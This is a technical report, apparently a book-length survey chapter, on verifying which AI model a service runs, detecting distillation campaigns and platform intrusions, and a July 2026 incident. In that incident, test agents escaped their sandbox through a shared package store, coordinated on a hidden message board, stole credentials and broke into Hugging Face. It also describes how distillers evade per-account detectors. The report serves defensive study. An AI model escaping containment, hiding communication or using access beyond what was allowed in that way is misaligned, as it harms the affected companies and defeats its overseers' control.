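These systems ran on different hardware, so the table shows only the general trend. FlashProve's figure is also an average over a batch of requests. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would take about nine seconds, more than 5,000 times as fast.

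Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens. The estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, but one pass through the model can cover a whole text. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving 2,048 tokens with zkLLM took about 25 minutes on a slower card. Solberg found Sable 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per parameter and token.

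Splitting the work can also speed up proving. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that zkGPT, a system for small language models, stopped getting faster beyond 16 threads on a machine with 192 cores. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately so that many machines can work at once, but noze points out that *NanoZK*'s complete tests used only a very small model.

Generating proofs still takes much longer than running the model. For the same text, FlashProve needed 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a common program for running models. At 110 tokens per second, proving a million tokens would occupy one H100 for about two and a half hours. Sable took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens comes to roughly $16 per million.

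Checking a proof is practical for an auditor but slow for someone waiting for an answer. A FlashProve proof is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. A Sable proof is 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

### What the new proofs leave out

FlashProve and Sable prove the output of a whole-number version of the model, while ordinary services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. A provider therefore has to serve the whole-number version and can't just attach proofs to its present service.

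That version can be slightly worse. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B gave the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. For two newer Qwen models, scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics fell by at most 1.7 percentage points. This seems acceptable for many uses if the provider tells its customers.

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens and does not check random sampling, which most chat services use. By default, each proof covers only the last token of a text, though an optional setting checks every token in a reply by a looser standard. A provider could also cut a reply short and still produce a valid proof for the shorter text. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop.

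Unlike Sable, FlashProve hides the model's weights. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a secret model completely, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve's developers formally proved that its protocol is secure, but they did not do this for the fast program that checks proofs in practice. They also warn that the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

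Song tries to avoid both the whole-number model and the heavy computation. The provider runs its normal software, commits to a record of the calculation, and then proves randomly chosen pieces of it within a tolerance for rounding. The formula for spot checks of model files applies here too. If half the work is bad, ten checks would all miss it only once in 1,024 attempts. But a provider can retry in private until the random choices avoid the bad pieces. To allow for 2⁶⁴ attempts, Song requires 105 checks in each of three groups if half the work is bad, and 691 in each if only a tenth is.

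The default threshold is half the work, so a provider could skip just under half every time. Song argues that common ways of saving money affect nearly all of a calculation, and he excludes more elaborate cheating that exploits the checks. His prototype took 450 seconds of GPU time with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters, so it is too early to call the approach cheaper in practice.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) goes further by having the provider reveal only the values along selected paths through the network. The provider needed under six milliseconds to commit to a calculation by a 7-billion-parameter model, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for it. Checking a few paths provides much less evidence about the calculation than a full proof does.

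### Why honest machines disagree

The simplest check would be to run the same model on the same prompt and compare the answers. This often fails even when everyone is honest, because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

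A GPU may add numbers in a different order depending on its type, the software and how many other requests it is handling, which can slightly change the result. If two possible next tokens are nearly tied, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then differ. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model that always chose its most likely token produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs on the same input. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) identifies the program that runs the model as another source of variation.

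Developers can remove much of this variation on fixed hardware by always adding numbers in the same order. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results across three generations of GPU, but only for the matrix multiplications in a model's linear layers. Until whole models produce identical outputs on different machines, an auditor has to decide how much difference to tolerate.

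### Testing the text alone

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a service's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. They count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If *P* is the trusted copy and *Q* the service, the test calculates

*D* = agreement within *P* + agreement within *Q* − 2 × agreement between *P* and *Q*.

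Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, but answers from different sources agree at 9. Then *D* = 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sources run the same model, *D* should be close to zero, and the auditor can simulate how much it would vary by chance.

Gao and colleagues' test detected compressed or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials, using 25 prompts and ten answers to each, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models and flagged 11, when chance would explain only one or two. Some services' answers differed more from the original model's than a completely different model's would have. The test doesn't show why a service differs, so these results don't prove cheating.

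Honest providers also choose different sampling settings or add their own instructions to the prompt. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, allow for this and look for a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. They run each answer through the claimed model and calculate

*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation,

where surprise measures how unlikely the model considers the words. They first adjust for the service's apparent randomness setting, then count answers with *z* above 3. For 200 requests, they raised an alarm when more than five to eight answers were this unusual, depending on the model and settings.

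The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. When a provider replaced 10% of answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It almost never detected the substitution in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model. When Mei and colleagues adapted Gao's test to tolerate the same honest variation, it detected none of the 10% substitutions they tried.

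An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents and took a few minutes on a GPU, so a customer could repeat it often. But the auditor needs the claimed model's weights, which rules out most commercial models. A provider that recognised the auditor could also use the claimed model only for the auditor's requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes another text-based test and acknowledges that it has not been tried against a provider that knows the method.

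### Checking seeds and activations

Auditors need less text when the provider cooperates. In Token-DiFR, one of Karvonen and colleagues' two methods, the provider and the auditor use the same random seed. The auditor runs the provider's finished reply through a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the seed should have selected at each position. More than 98% of tokens normally match. Where they don't, the auditor measures how far the provider's token scored below the expected one, because a near tie suggests harmless rounding.

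About 300 tokens were enough to detect, almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999), that a model had been compressed to 4 bits. Smaller changes, such as storing the model's working memory at lower precision, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Mixed hardware made detection harder. For one mixture-of-experts model, Karvonen and colleagues' standard score could not reliably distinguish a small change in the randomness setting from legitimate differences between two types of GPU.

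Activations contain more information than tokens. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider record the largest activations in the model's last layer in a compact form that takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The auditor recomputes them and accepts small differences. TOPLOC raised no false alarms in its developers' tests. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model on computers belonging to many people, used TOPLOC to check the computers' work up to 100 times as fast as they produced it.

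Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC, using a single threshold for all models, did not detect small changes such as quantisation. Their activation method, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit quantisation from as few as two tokens and sent 25% to 75% less data for the same accuracy.

Neither activation method shows how the provider chose the words. A provider could write a reply with a cheap model, or by hand, and then run the advertised model over it to get genuine activations. Having to run the advertised model removes most of the saving from using a cheaper one, but it would not deter someone who wants to change what the reply says. Token-DiFR would catch most such changes because the altered words would not match the seed.

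### Choosing between them

| Evidence | What the customer has to trust | Measured cost | What a dishonest provider could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The chip makers and everyone with physical access | 1–17% less speed in most tests, up to 40% if badly configured | Extract a key and forge the attestation |
| Full cryptographic proof | The cryptography and the checking program | 41–94 times the ordinary processing | Exploit whatever the proof does not cover, or provide no proof |
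| Seed or activation check | An auditor with the weights and prompts | Up to a few bytes per token, plus rerunning the model | With activations alone, supply text written another way |
| Text-only test | An auditor with a trusted copy of the model | Under $1 per audit in API charges | Treat the auditor differently, or substitute rarely |

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several statistical methods against evasive providers and suggested that TEEs could provide stronger evidence. That is good advice for a customer who mainly fears intruders or a cloud company's staff, since TEEs add modest overhead and already work with large models. After TEE.fail, it is weaker advice for a regulator who suspects the provider itself.

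Such a regulator could have the provider commit to every reply as it sent it, then ask for proofs of a random 1%. At FlashProve's lower overhead of 72 times, these proofs would add about 72% to the GPU time. If the provider had substituted another model in a tenth of its replies, 29 random checks would give a 95% chance of catching it. Nobody has yet tested this on a commercial service, which would also have to switch to whole-number arithmetic.

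Customers can run text-only tests on open models without the provider's permission, so the tests are worth running even though they cannot settle a dispute. A service that the tests flag is a good candidate for one of the more demanding checks.

All of these methods compare a service with a particular model, so somebody has to establish that this model is the right one. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, participants saw a practical use in showing that the deployed model is the one outside evaluators tested. The evaluators would have to record the model's hash or commitment when they tested it, and customers would have to check the service against that record.

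## Monitoring a platform for attacks and theft

An AI platform needs one kind of monitoring for intruders in its infrastructure, such as someone copying weights from storage with a stolen credential, and another for customers who misuse a model through its ordinary interface. A customer who copies a model by collecting its answers can log in normally and send only permitted requests, so infrastructure logs may show nothing wrong.

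### From records to alerts

| Record | What might raise an alert | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Logins | One account logs in from two countries within an hour | Security team, which can suspend the account |
| File reads | A job reads the weights of a model it does not serve | Security team and the job's owner |
| Network flows | A server that holds weights sends 40 GB to an unfamiliar address | Security team, which can isolate the server |
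| Job launches | Unapproved code starts on a training machine | Platform operators, who can stop the job |
| Model queries | Hundreds of accounts send variations of one prompt | Misuse team, which can restrict or ban the accounts |

The simplest alerts come from fixed rules, such as a limit on how much data a job may read. Others come from comparing activity with a baseline from earlier weeks. An alert of either kind is weak evidence on its own, because engineers travel and legitimate jobs sometimes move large files. Correlation strengthens the evidence by combining records that share an account, a machine or a time. If an account logs in from a new country, reads a weights file four minutes later and then starts a large transfer to an outside address, someone should investigate immediately. Connecting these events requires consistent account names and accurate clocks on all the platform's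 systems.

The person on duty also needs the authority to isolate a server without waiting for its owner. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, describes tests in which the American agency's red team broke into two organisations. The red team fully compromised both organisations, although one's security team isolated machines within minutes. The other's never detected the breach. Neither organisation was an AI platform, but missed and correlated alerts also mattered in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

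### How a model can be copied from its answers

To copy a model's abilities, an attacker sends it many prompts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and saves the answers *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. The attacker then trains another model, called the student, to reduce

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ),

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the saved answer. An answer with a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the total, and one with a probability of 50% adds only 0.7, so training pushes the student towards the original model's answers. This is called distillation. The attacker never sees the original weights, and the result is a different model with some of the same abilities.

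According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues first formalised model extraction in 2016 and copied decision trees and small neural networks with a moderate number of queries. Later researchers extended the attack to image classifiers and language systems, and in 2024 one group recovered part of the weights of production language models. Zhao (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, notes that attackers may also extract training data and hidden prompts.

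The number of answers an attacker needs depends on what the student model already knows. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) trained a student with 360 million parameters on mathematics problems. It first scored 3.5% on a school mathematics test, and gained 7.5, 10.4 and 15.9 percentage points from 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 answers. A slightly larger model that already had the skill gained 9.8 points from 100 answers and nothing more from 900, because it was only learning the expected format.

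### Detectors before 2025

Early detectors examined one account at a time. PRADA, from 2019, measured the distance between each new query and the closest earlier query from the same account. For ordinary users these distances roughly followed a bell curve, but an attacker's artificial queries distorted it. SEAT, from 2021, looked for accounts that sent many pairs of similar images.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested both methods on text in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. PRADA flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers, no better than chance. SEAT flagged 14.3% of ordinary users and 15.0% of attackers. These results show that a language-model service could not adopt either detector unchanged, but they do not measure how well the detectors work on image models, for which they were designed.

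### The campaigns reported in 2026

Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's interface as early as 2024. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At about the same time, Google reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

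In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Written reasoning is useful for training another model because it shows how to reach an answer, so Anthropic normally withholds the full text and returns a reference to it. Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the reasoning.

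Some companies also passed on their own customers' requests. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of them to Claude in ten days and showed customers the replies as if its Kimi model had written them. It also saved at least some of the exchanges and used them for training.

On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory about Chinese companies that were distilling American models on a large scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies asked American companies to detect such campaigns, alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share what they learn with one another.

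### Whether distillation is theft

Shepard (2026) reports in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that a Chinese embassy spokesperson rejected the accusations as an attack on the country's AI industry. A more substantial objection is that distillation is lawful and that developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Both the agencies and Anthropic accept that it is legitimate. In June, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation.

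The objection is a good argument against treating all distillation as an attack. It does not excuse the stolen payment cards, false identities and other companies' keys that Anthropic says the networks behind these campaigns used. Other conduct in the advisory is harder to classify. For example, buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers breaks a provider's terms of use, but that alone does not make it theft. Even the American treasury secretary spoke of sanctions for campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft", according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, which implies that some distillation is not IP theft.

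This distinction also limits detectors, because a customer's permission to train on the answers depends on the customer's identity and contract, and a prompt may contain no evidence of either.

### Staying below a per-account limit

Suppose a provider investigates any account that sends more than 100 requests a day. Moonshot's forwarded requests averaged 30,000 a day, so a single account sending them all would have exceeded the limit 300 times over. Moonshot used 5,380 accounts. The average was therefore

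300,000 ÷ (10 × 5,380) ≈ 5.6 requests per account per day.

The table compares this with two figures for Alibaba. The Standard reports the first, which comes from a letter Anthropic sent to two senators in June.

| Campaign | Requests per day | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, ten days | 30,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 640,000 | 25,000 | 26 |
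| Alibaba, at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 |

The limit would catch the average account only in the last row. To catch Moonshot's average account, the provider would have to lower the limit to five requests a day, which many ordinary users exceed. A few of Moonshot's accounts may have sent enough requests above the average to attract attention. Banning them would have done little, since the other accounts could have taken over their requests without reaching the limit.

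### Linking the accounts

A provider that links accounts can count their requests as a group. Eighteen of Moonshot's average accounts would together just exceed the limit of 100, and all 5,380 would reach 300 times the limit. In the February cases, Anthropic linked accounts through network addresses, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and request metadata. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further signs from the agencies' advisory, including use around the clock and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum.

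A group limit also catches honest customers. A company whose 50 employees each send six requests a day would send three times the limit. The provider could raise the limit in proportion to the number of accounts, but then the campaign, which also averages six requests per account, would pass again. Traffic volume alone therefore can't distinguish the campaign from honest use, so the provider also has to consider what the accounts ask and when.

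Links can be wrong too. With *n* accounts and a probability *p* that two unrelated accounts match on some signal, the expected number of false links is

*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 × *p*.

Among a million accounts, a signal that wrongly matches one in a million unrelated pairs would produce about 500,000 false links. Requiring a second, independent signal with the same error rate would reduce them to less than one. Real signals are rarely independent, though, because colleagues share an office network, a payment card and working hours.

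A platform can correctly link an account to an attack and still implicate people who had no part in it. Anthropic found one proxy service, a reseller that hides where requests come from, that had more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some campaigns used keys stolen from legitimate companies, so banning a key would cut off its owner.

Attackers also try to remove the signals. Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

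### Detection rates and delays

When nothing else links the accounts, a provider can still examine their queries. Liu and colleagues compare a window of 1,500 incoming queries with past traffic. Their test uses the same calculation that Gao and colleagues used to compare models, but it measures how similar the queries are in meaning instead of counting matching tokens. A high result means that users are asking about different things than before.

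The test raised false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary windows. It detected 59.0% of windows in which attackers had sent 5% of the queries, 93.7% at a share of 10%, and all of them at 25% or more. Smaller windows would give earlier warning but detected fewer attacks. In a separate experiment at the 5% share, the detection rate was 74.4% with windows of 1,500 queries and 1.2% with windows of 100.

Results were worse on real conversations. Khilar used about a million messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and treated each internet address as an account. He replaced 50 accounts at a time with simulated attackers, who each sent as many queries as a typical user. Liu and colleagues' method raised false alarms in 11.6% of ordinary weeks, though Khilar had set it to do so in 1%. It detected 60% of campaigns that used a mathematics dataset. Liu and colleagues had drawn their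 ordinary queries from fixed collections, while real users' interests change from week to week. Methods that examined one account at a time detected at most 1% of the campaigns.

Khilar's own detector looks for accounts whose topics have shifted in the same direction. An attacker can weaken the first version by padding each account with ordinary prompts. If an account's shift is (6, 8), for example, an equal number of ordinary prompts reduces it to about (3, 4). The direction has not changed, so a revised version ignores the length when it selects suspicious accounts. After fixing the design, Khilar tested both versions on 17 later weeks:

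| Traffic | First version raised an alarm | Revised version raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Mathematics dataset | 86% | 100% |
| Same dataset, half padding | 0% | 57% |
| Campaign designed to be hard to detect | 0% | 4% |
| Honest benchmarking from ten accounts | 87% | 100% |

The last row shows the main weakness. The detector cannot distinguish a distiller from a customer who uses ten accounts to test a model on a standard set of questions, because it responds to any coordinated change of topic.

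Detecting attackers was also easier in the test than it would be on a real service. The attackers held 14% to 50% of the accounts, and Khilar found no usable detector when they held 2.5% or less. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 attackers would make up 0.05%. A campaign that grew slowly enough to become part of the baseline reduced the revised version's detection rate from 98% to 32%. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect, with false alarms rising to 62.7% when attackers had supplied 5% of the past traffic used for comparison. Khilar recommends keeping old copies of the baseline so the provider can check whether the current one has drifted.

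Forwarded requests may be undetectable from their text because real users wrote them. Suppose an honest group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a fraction *π* of weeks. A detector with a false-alarm rate of at most *α* can then detect the campaign in at most *α*/*π* of weeks. For *α* = 1% and *π* = 10%, the maximum is 10%, however good the detector is. If there is some difference *D* between a campaign week and an ordinary one, the provider can detect the campaign by waiting about

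ln(1/*α*) ÷ *D* weeks.

With *α* = 1% and *D* = 1, this is 4.6 weeks, and halving *D* doubles the time. Imitating ordinary users imperfectly delays an attacker's detection but does not prevent it.

Some attackers need very little time. In Khilar's tests, the mathematics campaign usually caused an alarm in the first week, after 1,640 queries. By then the student had gained 8.8 points, more than half of what it gained from 10,000 queries. A stricter rule, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%, took three weeks to raise an alarm with the first version of the detector. Imitation also reduced what attackers gained, since the campaigns that evaded every detector gave the student at most 42% of the improvement from a detectable one. That figure comes from one small student and one test, with answers from existing datasets, so it may not hold for a large company copying a leading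 model.

Linking and query analysis work better together. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method found 96% to 100% of the full set. This result is optimistic because he gave the method the campaign's size and used the test data to set the threshold.

Reports of real campaigns include only what the provider found, so they do not give a detection rate, but they do contain some evidence about delay. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign involved more than 13 million exchanges. For Alibaba, the total was 28.8 million exchanges up to 5 June in the June letter, and 151 million from May to July in the September report. At least 122 million of these must have come after 5 June or been missed in the first count. Either Anthropic knew of the campaign and could not stop it quickly, or it had found only a small part of it.

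### Responding to a suspected campaign

Attackers who are banned learn that the provider has found them, so the agencies suggest varying the answers, limiting the depth of the reasoning, or sending suspected attackers to a weaker model without telling them. They also mention adding random noise to outputs, which makes the answers less accurate for everyone who receives them. According to Khilar, *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* proposes controlling the random seeds behind the answers in a way that makes distillation through many accounts less effective.

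Secretly giving suspected distillers a weaker model is risky when detectors confuse distillation with benchmarking, because a researcher flagged by mistake could publish results for the wrong model. Customers also test providers to detect this kind of secret substitution. The agencies recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes, but the provider first has to recognise them, and evaluators sometimes use ordinary accounts to avoid special treatment.

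Khilar suggests slowing down a suspicious group at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. In every simulated run, the test caught attackers who reassigned their work. However, it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts in 82% to 98% of runs, and it took twelve weeks.

Providers could also compare records such as network addresses, query volumes and timing, since a campaign spread across several providers may look small to each of them. RANE (2026) reports that Anthropic asked Congress to clarify antitrust rules so that American AI companies could share such information.

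### Logs that an intruder cannot rewrite

An intruder who controls a server can delete the records of the break-in. The platform should therefore send each record immediately to a separate system, where the server's administrators can add entries but not change them. A Merkle tree over the entries, as ETSI proposed, lets an auditor who holds a recent copy of the top hash detect later changes. If the platform sends out a new copy every ten minutes, an intruder who takes over the log system can rewrite at most the last ten minutes of entries without contradicting a copy that someone else holds.

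An intruder may also switch off logging before doing anything else, so each machine should send a regular signal, and a missing signal should trigger an alert. Numbering the log entries makes missing ones visible.

Outsiders may never see the logs. In September 2026 the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs of several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. A company has good reasons to withhold complete logs, which can contain customers' data and details useful to attackers. A Merkle tree partly solves this problem by letting the company release one entry and prove that it belongs to the log without revealing the others. For a log with a billion entries, the proof needs about 30 hashes. The proof would not show that the company had released every relevant entry.

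### Customers' privacy

Query monitoring means storing or analysing what people ask, which can be sensitive, and most of these people have done nothing wrong. The 2026 investigations found that the requests Chinese companies forwarded to Claude included names, email addresses, company documents and working passwords. Many of the people who wrote these requests had chosen another company's model and probably did not know that Anthropic was receiving their data.

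Login times, payment details and query volumes reveal less about users than their prompts, so a provider can check these first and read the prompts only when the other data justify it. It can also run the detector automatically and delete the prompts soon afterwards, keeping only numerical summaries. Those summaries still need protection, since they can reveal what a user asked about. Khilar warns that a statistic computed from all users' queries can also leak information, and wants human review before a provider acts against an account.

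Monitoring also conflicts with confidential inference, in which the provider cannot read the prompts. The provider could run the detector inside the protected environment and release only an alarm, but an analyst with only the alarm would find it hard to tell whether a customer was distilling the model or running a benchmark.

### Too many alerts

As with scans for malicious files, even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm the people who investigate the alarms. A service that receives 100 million queries a day would fill about 67,000 of Liu and colleagues' windows daily, and a false-alarm rate of 0.3% would produce 200 false alarms. Investigating each one for ten minutes would take 33 hours of work every day.

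Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to fewer than one a day if the errors were independent, but the chance of detecting a campaign that sends 5% of the queries would fall from 59% to 35%. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because an honest team running a long benchmark would set off the alarm repeatedly. If the provider records the reason for a false alarm, it can recognise the same team next time and make an exception. An attacker who takes over the team's account would benefit from that exception, so it should expire and apply only to the kind of work the team described.

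Khilar's detector tests a whole population once a week, so a false-alarm rate of 1.9% means about one false alarm a year. The populations tested had at most 252 accounts. A service with 100,000 accounts could divide them into 400 groups of 250, which would produce a manageable eight or so false alarms a week. But if 50 of the accounts were attackers, most groups would contain none of them and few would contain more than one. Grouping accounts by payment method, network or other links before testing would keep more of the attackers together.

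## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Both companies later published long accounts of the attack, so outsiders can see in unusual detail which security controls failed and which worked.

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and capture a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model trained to be very persistent, with the usual safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some of these may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

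Hugging Face's technical timeline of 27 July covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Most of these actions failed. On the busiest day, 11 July, the agents took 7,677 actions, or more than five a minute, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The total includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, partly from logs on an outside machine that the agents had taken over as a base.

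Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, read the agents' recorded reasoning and concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

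### Warnings from May onwards

The agents' machines had no direct internet access for these tests, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. OpenAI ran its own copy, which could fetch packages from the internet and which many agents shared. OpenAI's report gives these dates:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents in Artifactory | No response reported |
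| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team noticed at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | Investigated an alert but let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Rebuilt it and blocked the flaw it had found |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Detected nothing until 19 July |

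The June alert was the clearest missed chance. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. When Artifactory failed a week later, the leaders handling that incident did not know how important the agents' message board was. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC.

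OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. One agent, told to recreate a software library without seeing the original, broke into where it was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

### Separation of the test environment

OpenAI meant to separate the agents from the internet and from one another, but Artifactory, a service they were permitted to use, undermined both barriers. On 9 July the network controls blocked an agent that tried to connect to the internet directly. The agent then used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to send its requests from there.

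About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that 700 of them joined the attack. The board let agents use each other's findings. On 10 July, for example, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens that somebody had left in a public dataset, and posted them for the others. All 14 allowed changes to the users' accounts. Lasso Security had found the same weakness in 2023.

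OpenAI's two barriers both depended on agents being unable to misuse one shared program, so by RAND's standard for independent layers they were closer to one barrier than two.

### Dataset processing

Hugging Face's servers open datasets that strangers upload, for instance to show users the first few rows. On 11 July, malicious datasets exposed private files on the servers that processed them, and the servers later ran part of a dataset's content as code. The agents eventually ran their own code on 41 of these servers. Pickle files present the same danger, because their content can also run as code when a server opens them.

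Opinions differ on how hard the flaws were to exploit. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls them zero-days, meaning flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) says the entry required no sophisticated exploit. Both can be right, because a previously unknown flaw can still belong to a well-known type.

Better input checks might have kept the agents out, but the damage could spread because these servers also held production credentials. Researchers had earlier demonstrated the same weakness in Hugging Face's file-conversion service.

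### Credentials with too many permissions

The agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on one server to controlling large parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure, mostly by using credentials they found along the way. According to noze, the most damaging credential belonged to a service account shared by several clusters (sets of machines that Kubernetes manages together). A configuration error had placed this account in a group with unrestricted administrator rights. Programs on a compromised server could also read the key that signed identity tokens, so the agents could make valid tokens. They used a stolen network key to connect to Hugging Face's private network.

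The two companies describe the extent of this access differently. According to noze's account of Hugging Face's timeline, the shared account gave administrator access to several clusters. OpenAI's report mentions administrator-level access to one cluster and a highly privileged program running in another. The report also shows that tighter permissions worked where they existed. One agent obtained a server's temporary credentials and tried to read the cluster's stored secrets, but was denied access.

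The damage was limited partly because the agents held back. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, said that the agents only simulated every destructive command they sent to the cloud provider (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The lack of destruction is therefore poor evidence that Hugging Face's controls would have prevented it.

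### Alerts that nobody connected in time

Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack. But the system did not raise the alerts' severity as it should have, and nobody connected the signals while the agents were expanding their access. Much of this happened over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-assisted system with eventually correlating the signals and exposing the intrusion. The security team cut off the agents' network access on 13 July.

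OpenAI took longer to detect the activity. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, more than eleven days after the agents had regained internet access, and only because agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them, and the companies realised they were investigating the same incident.

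The evidence was also hard to read because the agents had compressed and scrambled much of their traffic. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face had to decode the traffic to find the rest. It first tried commercial AI models, whose safeguards blocked much of the work because the logs were full of attack code. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

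### The data reached and the package checks

Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. The agents also read an internal database and records of search queries. OpenAI's report also lists four private code repositories and credentials for cloud accounts and for Hugging Face's private network and messaging system. Agents copied some private data into public datasets on the hub, which could have exposed it to other people.

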